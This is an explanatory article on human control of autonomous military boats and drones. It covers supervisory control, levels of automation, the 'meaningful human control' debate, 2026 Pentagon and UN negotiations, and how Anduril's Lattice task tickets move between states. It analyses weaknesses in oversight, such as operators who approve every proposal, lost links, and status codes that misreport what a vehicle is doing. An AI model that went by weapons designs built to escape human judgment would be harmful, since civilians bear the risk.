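# Human control of autonomous military units through command interfaces

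## From flying one vehicle to supervising many

Armed forces operate aircraft, boats and ground vehicles with no crew aboard. An unmanned unit is one such vehicle or a group of them, whatever its degree of autonomy. People direct these units, usually from a ground station, a ship or a headquarters. For decades, one person or a small team steered a single vehicle by radio. Increasingly, one person directs several vehicles through software that does the steering. The software and displays people use to task, watch and stop the vehicles make up a command interface.

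Unmanned fleets are growing. *REPMUS 26* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that more than 60 unmanned craft took part in a mock attack on a Portuguese frigate and in its defence at a naval exercise in September 2026. The Pentagon wants to bring its scattered drone programmes under a single Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* (Gilissen, 2026) describes a similar shift in civilian fleets, from one operator per vessel to operators who oversee several at once.

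The roles of operator and commander are easy to confuse. The operator sits at the interface, issues tasks, approves actions and intervenes. The commander holds legal authority over the mission, sets its purpose, limits and rules, and may never see the operator's screen. US policy distinguishes the two roles. The glossary of *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that "commanders or operators" did not mean to target. On a small mission, one person may fill both roles. When two people fill them, the interface can offer the operator an option that the commander has already ruled out, or present a decision that only the commander may make. Armies use the term mission command for the old problem of how much a commander should leave to a subordinate's judgement.

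### What the operator stopped doing

Under direct remote control, the operator makes every correction by hand. When the camera shows a boat drifting left, the operator moves the stick, the boat turns, and a new picture arrives. Because nobody is steering when the operator looks away, one person can hardly control two vehicles this way, let alone twelve. The method also depends on a radio link that can carry the picture to the operator and the corrections back to the boat without much delay.

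Engineers working on undersea vehicles met these limits early. Muddy water obscured the view, mechanical arms were clumsy, and delays on the link made fine corrections hard. Nobody in the 1970s could build a robot that could do one-off seabed jobs by itself. Their solution was supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors from a distance while a machine carries out the continuous work. The machine has sensors, motors and a computer, and it can run unaided for short periods under restricted conditions. The person occasionally reprograms it or takes the controls.

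In the late 1970s, for example, an operator at MIT could program an experimental arm to take a nut off a bolt. The operator first placed the gripper on the nut and recorded the position, then entered a short list of instructions: grip, turn 180 degrees, pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on its thread, and the program sent the arm back for another turn. Otherwise the nut was free and the program ended. After this setup, the operator could run the whole routine with one button and interrupt it by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

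The operator no longer turned the arm's wrist, but had made a more important decision about how much resistance would count as "still attached". A badly chosen threshold would have made the arm pull at a stuck nut or move away without it, and the mistake would have shown only after the threshold was in the program. The operator's work had become planning, giving orders, watching and adjusting, and intervening, of which only intervening resembles flying.

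*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the field's best-known scale, the ten levels of automation, which describes how much of the work passes from the person to the computer. In the form that later writers usually quote, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3, and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation only if the person says yes (approval by consent). At level 6 it goes ahead after a set time unless the person says no (action unless vetoed). At level 7 it acts and then reports. It reports less often at levels 8 and 9, and at level 10 it acts without consulting or reporting to anyone.

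The scale makes it easy to rate a whole system with a single number, a weakness that matters for weapons. In 2000, Sheridan and two colleagues proposed rating four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine may rate high on gathering information and low on choosing an action.

Once a vehicle could hold its own course, one person could in principle supervise several. In the National Academies' *DoD R&D Efforts in Ground-Control Systems* (2018), the record of a workshop session, Mark Draper of the Air Force Research Laboratory described how military research moved from operators of a single aircraft to one operator controlling many, and named workload and attention management as the major challenges. Grant Taylor of the US Army described operators of several aircraft as "drowning in data, starved for information". An audience member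 objected that some speakers described the controller as a remote pilot, whereas an air traffic controller directs aircraft without flying them. Chris Miller, who had presented the Navy's work on swarms, agreed and said researchers were still exploring what the operator's role should be. In a swarm, a large group of simple robots with no central control, the user typically cannot address an individual robot.

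One way to reduce the overload is to have a software agent supervise several vehicles while a person supervises the agent. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes a US Army Research Laboratory programme that used this arrangement. In one set of simulations, the operator managed a convoy of an unmanned ground vehicle, an unmanned aircraft and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats in every direction. The agent suggested new routes when something unexpected happened. Short written reasons for the suggestions helped operators avoid misusing them, but superfluous information made the operators' performance worse.

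Barnes and colleagues compare such an agent to a soldier who is always subordinate to a commander. They also concede that requiring human agreement to every machine decision may be impractical when events move fast, and that combat is too volatile for an operator to schedule attention among many units. This volatility weakens any fixed estimate of how many units one person can supervise (called fan-out), because twelve boats with a contact each need more attention than twelve boats with none.

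### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military autonomy usually classify systems by a person's role in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop when the machine waits for that person before it acts. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself but the person can watch and interrupt it. People are out of the loop when the machine acts and nobody can affect it in time.

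Under the Pentagon's definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but also lets the operator step in and end an engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in 2026 after the White House ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive, matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one.

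CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that American policy did not require a human in the loop and did not contain the phrase. The 2023 glossary has no entry for the phrase either. Many people, including senior officers, nonetheless believe that the policy requires a human in the loop.

These official classes are based on one function, the selection and engagement of targets. Under the Department of Defense definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to its target, so long as the operator decides which targets to engage. So a weapon can have "a human in the loop" even if its operator only makes a single choice from a list drawn up by software.

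It makes more sense to ask whether a person is in, on or out of the loop for each function separately. On an armed patrol boat, all three can be true within the same minute. The navigation software swerves around a buoy before anyone ashore could react, so people are out of the loop for collision avoidance. The recognition software labels an approaching vessel, and the label stands unless the operator changes it, so the operator is on the loop. The gun stays locked until a person approves a shot, which puts that person in the loop. A person's role can also change within one function. Barnes and colleagues give the example of missile defence, where the operator can override the automatic system up to a critical time limit, after which it engages by itself.

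How much control an operator has depends on how the machine is set up as well as on the machine itself. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can run a whole mission alone. Just Security reports that in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the operator makes the final call to engage or abort. Switching between the two arrangements would not require rebuilding the aircraft.

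### Twelve boats at a harbour mouth

The US Army has already tried something close to the example used in the following sections. *HavocAI USVs With SAIC Routers Escort Army Ship in Exercises* (Burgess, 2026) describes six unmanned boats, each 14 feet long and capable of 15 knots, surrounding an Army vessel. When another boat approached, the nearest escort left the formation to counter it. Paul Lwin, head of the company that makes the boats, said they had worked out how to keep protecting the ship "with no humans in the loop". His phrase doesn't specify whether a soldier could have called the escort back, which is the difference between a human being on the loop and out of it. The soldiers trained for two days to launch the boats and run the software.

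Suppose a larger patrol of twelve unmanned boats guards the approach to a harbour. Each boat can reach 15 metres per second (about 29 knots) and carries a radar, a camera, a loudspeaker and a small gun. One operator sits ashore at a command interface, and the commander is at a headquarters elsewhere. The commander has drawn a line across the approach that no unidentified vessel may cross, and has ordered that no gun may fire without a person's approval.

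A contact appears 3,000 metres outside the line, heading in at 10 metres per second. It will reach the line in 300 seconds. Thirty seconds later boat 7, the nearest, sets off from 1,700 metres away from the contact. The two close at 25 metres per second, so boat 7 comes within hailing distance, 200 metres, a minute later.

| Time | What happens | What a person could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patrol | The commander issues the orders and technicians load the settings | What the patrol is for, which contacts matter, what force is allowed and who may approve it |
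| 0 s | Radar picks up the contact and software opens a track, a running record of its position and course | Very little; the filter settings determine what reaches the screen |
| 10 s | Software labels the contact "small motorboat, unidentified" | The operator can open the camera picture and correct the label |
| 20 s | Software proposes sending boat 7 | The operator can agree, pick another boat or wait |
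| 30–90 s | Boat 7 steers itself towards the contact | The operator can stop it or take over the steering |
| 90 s | Boat 7 hails the contact, now 2,100 m from the line | The operator can speak, listen for an answer and call the commander |
| 90–300 s | The contact holds its course | The operator can order boat 7 to follow or block; the operator or the commander, depending on the rules, can approve a shot |
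| 300 s | The contact turns away or crosses the line | The operator can recall boat 7; the commander can order a pursuit |

On paper, people have a say at nearly every step, but their actual influence varies greatly. A low wooden skiff that returns too faint an echo never becomes a track, so it doesn't appear on the screen and the operator cannot decide anything about it. Whoever chose the filter weeks earlier had more influence over that skiff than anyone on duty. The operator can easily correct a wrong label, but only after opening the picture, and there are eleven other boats to look at. If the label isn't corrected, a person asked at 200 seconds to approve a shot at a "hostile craft" is judging a description that software wrote at 10 seconds.

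Sending boat 7 leaves a gap in the patrol, even though it looks like the mildest decision in the table because the operator can reverse it. By the time of the hail, the boat is 900 metres out of position and needs another minute to return, so the gap lasts about two minutes. If the motorboat is a decoy, the dispatch mattered most because it opened that gap.

Time matters most in the decision to fire, because a shot cannot be taken back. The operator has 210 seconds between hailing the contact and the contact reaching the line. Suppose the operator needs 30 seconds to understand the situation, 60 seconds to reach the commander, and another 60 seconds to explain and get an answer. That leaves 60 seconds to act. If boat 2 has kept the operator busy for a minute, no time remains, even though every button on the screen still works.

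*US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (Sampson, 2026) reports that, after another exercise with unmanned boats, an industry representative said the boats' information had compressed the commander's decision-making "from hours to seconds". Faster reporting can leave more of the 210 seconds for judgement, but that gain is lost if the procedure then expects an answer in seconds.

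Nearly every operator action in the table also requires a working connection. The US Navy first sent an unmanned surface vessel to sea with a carrier strike group in October 2026, and Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised the problem of losing the ship that controls it. The harbour patrol has the same problem with its operator ashore. A unit that can no longer exchange messages with its operator is in a state called lost link. In that state, boat 7 can rely only on behaviour that was set beforehand.

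Governments and scholars disagree about how much understanding, time and power people need before a use of force counts as theirs, a standard they call meaningful human control. Under any version of the standard, one still has to ask at which of these points, with the motorboat and with the twelve boats, the person has real power to change the outcome.

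## What counts as meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a 2013 paper in which Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) traces the term's history and quotes the paper's central demand for such control "over individual attacks". This wording has caused much of the later trouble because it requires control over each use of force rather than over a mission or a weapon.

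### From a slogan to a definition

In papers from the same year, Article 36 divided the idea into information, action and accountability. The operator and the people who plan an attack need adequate information about the area, the aim of the mission, the reason the system suggested a particular target, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

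Moyes and the political scientist Heather Roff reworked the list in 2016. They started from two cases they expected nearly everyone to reject: a machine that applies force with no human control at all, and a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, without clearly understanding the situation. In their version, the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. Humans must act in a timely way and be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable to a certain standard.

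The 2013 list placed no demands on the machine itself and did not mention timing. Suppose the harbour operator gets perfect information about the motorboat 295 seconds after the first radar contact. The operator can press the button, but the boat will cross the line in five seconds. This is clearly a failure only under the 2016 list.

Both lists state what control requires but don't explain what it is. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an explanation based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the mechanism that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. They derived two conditions from this theory. The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The tracing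 condition requires the system's actions to be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" in at least one relevant person.

On the harbour patrol, the commander's reason for drawing the line is to keep attackers out without hurting anyone else. If a fishing boat with a dead engine drifts across, a system that tracks this reason holds back, but one that reacts only to the crossing does not, even though it has followed its settings.

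Tracing fails in a different way, when no one person has enough understanding and authority to answer for a mistake. For example, a technician may know that the recognition software misreads wet wooden hulls but have no say in where the boats go, while the commander sends them out without knowing about the flaw.

Neither condition requires a person to sit at a screen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nonetheless concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, because such weapons could not follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to the morally important features of their surroundings.

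### Control, judgment, supervision and presence

Presence, supervision, judgment and control are different things, though official statements often use the words interchangeably. A person is present if they sit at the command interface, whatever they are doing there. They supervise if they watch the units and could interrupt them. They exercise judgment if they weigh the facts and decide what ought to happen. They have control if a different decision by them would have led to a different outcome.

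An operator may correctly judge that the motorboat is harmless but be unable to recall boat 7 because the radio link has failed. Another operator may stop boat 7 by accidentally pressing the wrong key, which changes the outcome without any judgment. The commander who drew the line weeks ago exercised judgment and, even while asleep, still has some control over tonight's events.

Human presence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. Even though Wood defends autonomous weapons, he accepts that presence is not sufficient, because an operator whose job is to press the release button may not understand the machine and the situation well enough to make the act meaningful.

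### The case for requiring it

Advocates of the standard argue from law, from responsibility and from dignity. Each argument supports a somewhat different rule.

The law of armed conflict obliges attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and to take precautions. The *Rolling text* (2025) places these duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". It is a draft by the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The argument for human control rests on these duties and on the claim that nobody can list in advance every circumstance that matters. For example, the skipper of a targeted motorboat may wave a white cloth, or a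 ferry may pass behind the boat. On this view, a person has to judge each attack close to the moment force is used.

The last step of the argument is the weak one, because people can judge in advance and then restrict the weapon so that their judgment holds. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a tractor. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or send it there only at night, when farmers are almost certainly gone from the fields but enemy tanks may be present.

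Whether a person can safely judge a target in advance depends on how long the facts stay the same. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian bus, which may be a military target while it carries soldiers but is civilian again once they get off. A warship stays military, so an advance judgment is much safer for the warship than for the bus. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. The legal argument supports limits on time, place and type of target, and it supports requiring a person to approve each shot only where the facts change too quickly for those limits to work.

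The argument from responsibility is that someone must be able to answer for a death. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if a machine chooses its own targets, neither its programmer nor the commander can fairly be blamed for a choice they did not make, and punishing the machine is senseless. The usual objection is that anyone who releases a weapon they cannot predict is responsible for releasing it. Wood compares them to a shooter who fires blindly into the air and doesn't control where each bullet lands, but is plainly guilty of gross negligence.

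This objection holds when the commander was reckless. It is less convincing when the designers, testers, commander and operator all took reasonable care and the boats still killed a fishing crew. A state can then assign liability by rule, much as the law makes employers pay for accidents, but assigning liability afterwards doesn't mean anyone could have prevented the deaths. The argument justifies naming a responsible person before the mission and giving that person real authority over it, but it doesn't justify requiring them to approve every shot.

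The argument from dignity is that nobody should be killed because a sensor reading matched a profile, without a human considering whether to kill them. On this view, such a killing is wrong even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers. Critics reply that artillery crews routinely shell positions without considering the individuals there, and that people under fire may care more about their chances of survival than about who or what selected them. Defenders can answer that the gunners did at least decide to kill the people in that position.

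Whoever is right, this argument covers only weapons aimed at people, so it applies if the motorboat has a crew but not if it is a remotely steered bomb. It therefore makes a better case for banning autonomous weapons that target people than for a general standard of control. The ICRC asks for such a ban, but its working paper relies mostly on practical and legal dangers, such as attacks on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

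### When the demand asks too much

Wood accepts that people must control their weapons but argues that some versions of the "meaningful human control" standard are "bans in disguise". If the standard requires direct control over individual attacks, no weapon may select and engage a target without a person involved at that moment. That would rule out existing anti-missile defences and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at armoured vehicles. It might even rule out a shell that scatters several warheads, since nobody can foresee the exact conditions in which each one will strike. Wood adds that in law an "attack" can be a larger operation made up of many strikes.

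The phrase "in disguise" is a little unfair to some of the campaigners. As Wood acknowledges, Human Rights Watch wrote openly in 2016 that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee the control it wanted. But the point about missile defence still holds, because anyone who accepts those defences has already accepted that a person can exercise enough control in advance, at least against some targets.

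Wood also rejects the tracking condition, using the example of an office thermostat that keeps the room at 72 degrees Fahrenheit, as its owner intended. If a colleague with a medical condition visits and the room is too cold for them, the thermostat does not respond to the moral reason for turning up the heat. Wood concludes that the thermostat was under control all along and the owner was forgetful. No rule of international law requires a weapon to respond to reasons.

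The example shows that a device can be under control without understanding anything. Tracking could still be the right test, because its defenders can apply it to the whole arrangement of people, orders and software. If the owner checks the diary each morning and adjusts the setting, the arrangement responds to the colleague's needs. A harbour patrol can be responsive in the same way if its operator can tell a drifting fishing boat from an attacker and call off the response.

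Wood goes too far in claiming that even someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun. If being able to pull the trigger is enough, then "meaningful" adds nothing, and any army that can switch a weapon on meets the standard. Wood's argument about advance limits is much better. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. On the harbour patrol, the commander's line is part of the policy loop, and the decision to shoot is part of the firing loop. Some writers who place most of the control in the policy loop prefer the term "meaningful human command".

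For Wood, this defence holds only if the users act in good faith and know the weapon's weaknesses, the limits on area and duration are narrow, and the weapon does not learn new behaviour during the mission. Even then, an unidentified motorboat near a busy harbour is a hard case, because fishermen, smugglers and attackers may all use the same kind of boat.

### What the rules require

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let operators and commanders apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". The US government told UN experts in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation.

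The directive is more specific about equipment. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give them transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

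The three interface requirements would improve the harbour patrol, but they don't limit how many boats one operator may supervise or set a minimum time for a decision. An interface could meet all three requirements and still give its operator only four seconds to approve a shot.

The 2023 text may change. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had published no new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that draws on the Washington Post.

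A related contract dispute had already broken out in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the AI company Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic considered the models too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, and refused to allow their use for that purpose or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

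In the UN talks, the expert group replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suggests that some states found the older phrase too political. The group's December 2025 draft attached a fairly practical list of measures to the new one:

- People must work within a responsible chain of command, and a person must assess the legal obligations.
- States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself.
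- The weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning.
- People must be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it must be able to destroy or disable itself.
- States should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The draft also recommended understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Nearly all of its recommendations concern the policy loop. None requires a person to approve each shot, so the draft was already closer to Wood's position than to Article 36's original demand.

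The text then became weaker. According to the ICRC, the draft report of July 2026 still required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but no longer limited their targets to objects that are military by nature. Tan reports that on the last day of talks in September, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the removal of several safeguards, including requirements for predictable and reliable operation, for ethical considerations, and for a person to review targets identified by an AI system before a strike. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Yu (2026) reports in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* that the rewriting took place in the final 15 hours. Tan notes that the Pentagon's directive contains provisions similar to some of those removed.

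The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, although its members disagreed about the text. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate denied that "control and human judgment" meant constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. A transcript of the following week's preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records Russia's view that human control is important but that each state should decide its form and methods. Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), also said the text fell short of the progress made in the talks, but considered it good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

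The group's chair also explained that the text defines these weapons by what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A system falls within the definition if people give it a category of targets and it picks the individual objects. It may fall outside if the attackers have themselves identified a particular formation as the target. Under this reading, an order to the harbour boats to "engage any unidentified vessel past the line" would make them autonomous weapons, while an order to engage three vessels that the operator has marked might not.

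The treaty's review conference, which opened on 16 November 2026, considered whether to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. However, the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night of bargaining, the text still offered a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

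The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", so the older phrase is still used outside the negotiating text.

The United States and China also discussed the matter directly that month, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to China's account, reported in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements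 released after the talks. The two accounts also differ in substance, because an operator who approves whatever appears on the screen is involved in every decision but may not control any of them.

### Four questions for any design

The definitions disagree about where control belongs, but they share enough to yield four questions about any person who is supposed to have it:

1. Does the person understand enough about the situation and the machine?
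2. Do they have enough time to use that understanding?
3. Do they have the power to change the outcome?
4. Can others trace the decision to them, as someone who understood it and had authority over it?

Understanding comes from the "information" requirement in both early lists, and time comes from Roff and Moyes. Power separates control from judgment. It also covers the part of tracking that depends on people, because someone must be able to change the system's behaviour when the reasons change. The fourth question adds authority to the tracing condition, so a technician who knew of a flaw but could do nothing about it doesn't count.

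These questions can be tried on three familiar cases.

| | Understanding | Time | Power | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier who lays an anti-tank mine | Good on the day, worse every week | Ample before laying it, none when a vehicle arrives | Complete until the soldier leaves, then little | To the soldier and the commander, while records last |
| Operator who fires a guided missile at an identified warship | Good, if the identification is right | Before launch | Before launch, and in flight only if the missile accepts an abort order | To the operator and whoever authorised the shot |
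| Operator who approves every proposal | Little or none | Possibly enough, but unused | On paper | To a name in a log |

Wood treats anti-tank mines and fire-and-forget missiles as obviously acceptable, and uses them to show that control need not last until impact. This is convincing for the missile. A missile flying at 300 metres per second reaches a target 9 kilometres away in 30 seconds, during which a vessel moving at 10 metres per second covers 300 metres. Little of what the operator knew at launch is likely to have changed. The argument is less convincing for a weapon that searches an area for two hours, because the same vessel could travel 72 kilometres in that time, and boats that were far from the area at launch could be inside it by the end.

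How much control a person keeps after releasing a weapon depends on how long it stays active and how fast its surroundings change. A soldier may choose the spot for a mine with great care, but the mine will react the same way months later, when the front has moved and a farmer drives a tractor over it. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because they go on killing civilians long after the fighting ends. A mine that disables itself after a week keeps the consequences closer to what the soldier could foresee. The same considerations apply to units that continue an attack after losing their link to the operator, as some drones in Ukraine do.

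By contrast, an operator who approves everything is present for every decision but changes none of them. Suppose the software for the twelve boats proposes an action every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour, and nine of those proposals are mistakes. If the operator approves all 180, the boats do what they would have done alone, only slightly later. The tracing condition requires understanding, and the operator's name beside each mistake in the log is not evidence of it.

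A perfect approval rate doesn't prove that an operator is failing to check proposals, because a careful operator who receives 180 sound proposals will also approve all 180. Careful and careless operators differ only in what they would do with a bad proposal, so an armed force that wants to tell them apart must find out how they respond to mistakes. Some designers try to change that response with cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a recommendation.

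A good answer to one question can't make up for a complete failure on another. An operator who understands the situation and has ten minutes to act still has no control over boat 7 if the radio link is dead. Short of such failures, the answers are matters of degree, and neither the Pentagon's directive nor the December 2025 UN draft specifies how much time or understanding is enough.

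## Orders written as task tickets

Before boat 7 can investigate the motorboat, its software must receive the order in a form it can act on. A command interface can express the order as a task ticket, a structured record of one order with an author, an assignee, parameters and a status that changes as the work proceeds. Help desks similarly turn each complaint into a numbered record that somebody owns until it is closed.

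A task ticket is a single order that the operator can issue, change and close while the patrol is under way. A mission plan covers the whole patrol, with routes, timings and fallback behaviour for all twelve boats, and staff write most of it before the boats leave. A ticket contains more than a waypoint, which is only a position for the vehicle to pass through, with no instructions about what to do there or when the job is over. Unlike an officer who says "go and see who that is, but don't frighten the fishermen", an operator writing a ticket can't rely on a listener who knows the harbour, can ask questions and can work out what to do if the contact turns round.

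### What goes on the form

Lattice, Anduril's command software, is a well-documented example, because the company publishes instructions for programmers who want to connect their own vehicles to it. In Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks*, the main fields of a new task are a description, a specification, an author and an assignee. The description is free text of up to 4,096 characters for people to read. The specification holds the order in machine-readable form. The order to boat 7 might look like this:

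| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Identify the motorboat approaching the line |
| Specification | Investigate track 31 at 15 m/s, keep 200 m away, expire after 10 minutes |
| Author | Planning software, on behalf of the duty operator |
| Assignee | Boat 7 |

This specification uses fields from the "Investigate" task, one of 19 task types in an older Anduril guide, *Integrate with Lattice Tasking*. Other types include shadowing an object, searching an area and striking a target. The strike form has fields for the target, the type and number of munitions, the angle of approach, the release altitude and the desired time of impact. It has no field for the reason for the strike or the circumstances that should stop it.

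The author of a ticket may be a person or a service, and Anduril's sample programs include one of each. An older reference page, Anduril's *GetTask*, also lists an "on behalf of" field. That field matters on the harbour patrol, where software proposes sending boat 7 and the operator merely agrees. An investigator needs both names on the ticket to tell that software picked the boat and a person agreed. In the sample programs, the program that creates the task also fills in the author's name, so how far the name can be trusted depends on the login check behind it.

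Each unit publishes a catalogue of the tasks it can perform. According to Anduril's *Define a task*, an operator can assign a unit only the tasks in its catalogue. If boat 7's catalogue includes "Investigate" and "Shadow" but not "Strike", the operator cannot send it a strike ticket. Like the radar filter, the catalogue limits the operator's choices in advance.

The catalogue can also block good orders. Boat 7 may be strong enough to tow a drifting fishing boat clear of the line, but if the catalogue has no towing task, the operator has no ticket to send. Organisations can write their own task forms, so a technician could add one, but probably not in the 300 seconds before the fishing boat drifts across the line.

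Software can check a ticket against the form before sending it. The check will catch a word where a number belongs, but not a distance of 20 metres where the operator meant 200.

### From "sent" to "done"

Anduril's *Integrate an agent* and Anduril's *Lifecycle* set out the states a ticket passes through. Here are the states for boat 7's order, with invented times that fit the patrol:

| Time | State | Who or what changes it | What it means |
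|---|---|---|---|
| 25 s | Created | The operator, by pressing "Execute Task" | A record of the order exists ashore |
| 25 s | Sent | Lattice's task service | The order has gone out, with no receipt yet |
| 26 s | Machine receipt | Communications software for boat 7 | Some system answered, but not yet the one that runs the boat |
| 27 s | Acknowledged | Boat 7's mission software | The system responsible for the work has the order |
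| 28 s | Will comply | Boat 7's mission software | The software has accepted the order |
| 30 s | Executing | Boat 7's mission software | The boat turns towards the motorboat |
| 95 s | Done | Boat 7's mission software | The boat is within 200 m and has sent a clear picture |

A person makes only the first of these changes. "Done" means just that the boat assigned the task has met its software's condition for finishing it. At 95 seconds the motorboat is still heading for the line, 2,050 metres away, and possibly nobody knows who is aboard.

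A ticket can also end as "done, not OK", with an error code. "Timeout" means the task service stopped waiting for the unit to respond, and "failed" means the unit tried but could not do the job. "Cancelled" means the operator withdrew the order, but the unit's software can reject a cancellation once the ticket has been sent.

"Rejected" means that the unit turned the order down. Anduril tells programmers that a unit "isn't obligated to accept every task" and should first check that it can do what the ticket requires. If the operator orders boat 7 to travel at 18 metres per second, the software should reject the order, because the boat can reach only 15. A rejection at 28 seconds leaves the operator time to correct the speed or send another boat. The operator also needs to know the reason, and a programmer writes the message that explains it. Anduril's sample message for a failed task gives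 "an internal error" as the cause, which wouldn't help an operator decide whether to try again.

"Will comply" comes from military radio, where a person who says "wilco" is promising to carry out an order they have heard and understood, and can be punished for ignoring it. In Lattice, it is a status code that a program may return with or without first checking the battery, the route and the weather.

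A task's status may not show what a vehicle is doing. Anduril's sample program reports "executing" as soon as a task arrives, even if the task contains no target or is of a type the program doesn't recognise, and no vehicle moves. The program is a teaching example, and the guide tells programmers to add proper checks. But the status on an operator's screen in a real system depends on the same kind of code, so an armed force has to test whether its boats do what their software reports.

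Units also don't have to report every state. Anduril calls the model "intentionally flexible", and in one of its examples a task goes straight from machine receipt to executing. A missing "will comply" might mean that boat 7 has a problem, or only that its manufacturer never programmed that report. An operator with boats from two manufacturers would have to remember which boats send it.

A ticket stuck at "sent" is more worrying. Lattice does not wait for a receipt when it delivers a task, and the guide warns that a unit may silently skip a task if its connection drops unnoticed. A regular "heartbeat" signal lets the unit's software notice the break and reconnect. On one of Lattice's two connection types, the signal comes every 30 seconds by default, during which the motorboat covers 300 metres. On the other, the signal is off until a programmer turns it on.

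Even after delivery, the ticket ashore and the ticket on the boat can differ. According to Anduril, a query returns the latest version known to the task service by default, but it can instead return the latest version that the unit acknowledged or updated. If the operator changes the distance from 200 to 400 metres just as boat 7's link fades, the screen may show 400 while the boat keeps to 200.

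Information about the contact can also become outdated. A ticket can include a copy of the contact's record, and this copy does not change during the task unless the unit's software fetches a newer one. If the operator relabels the motorboat "fishing boat" at 60 seconds, boat 7 may continue its task using the old label, "unidentified".

Public documentation does not show how any navy or army has configured its own system. Anduril instructs customers to keep classified and export-controlled information out of the registry that stores their task forms, and new collections of forms are private by default. Outsiders cannot check whether fielded weapons have stricter forms, extra approvals or different grounds for rejection.

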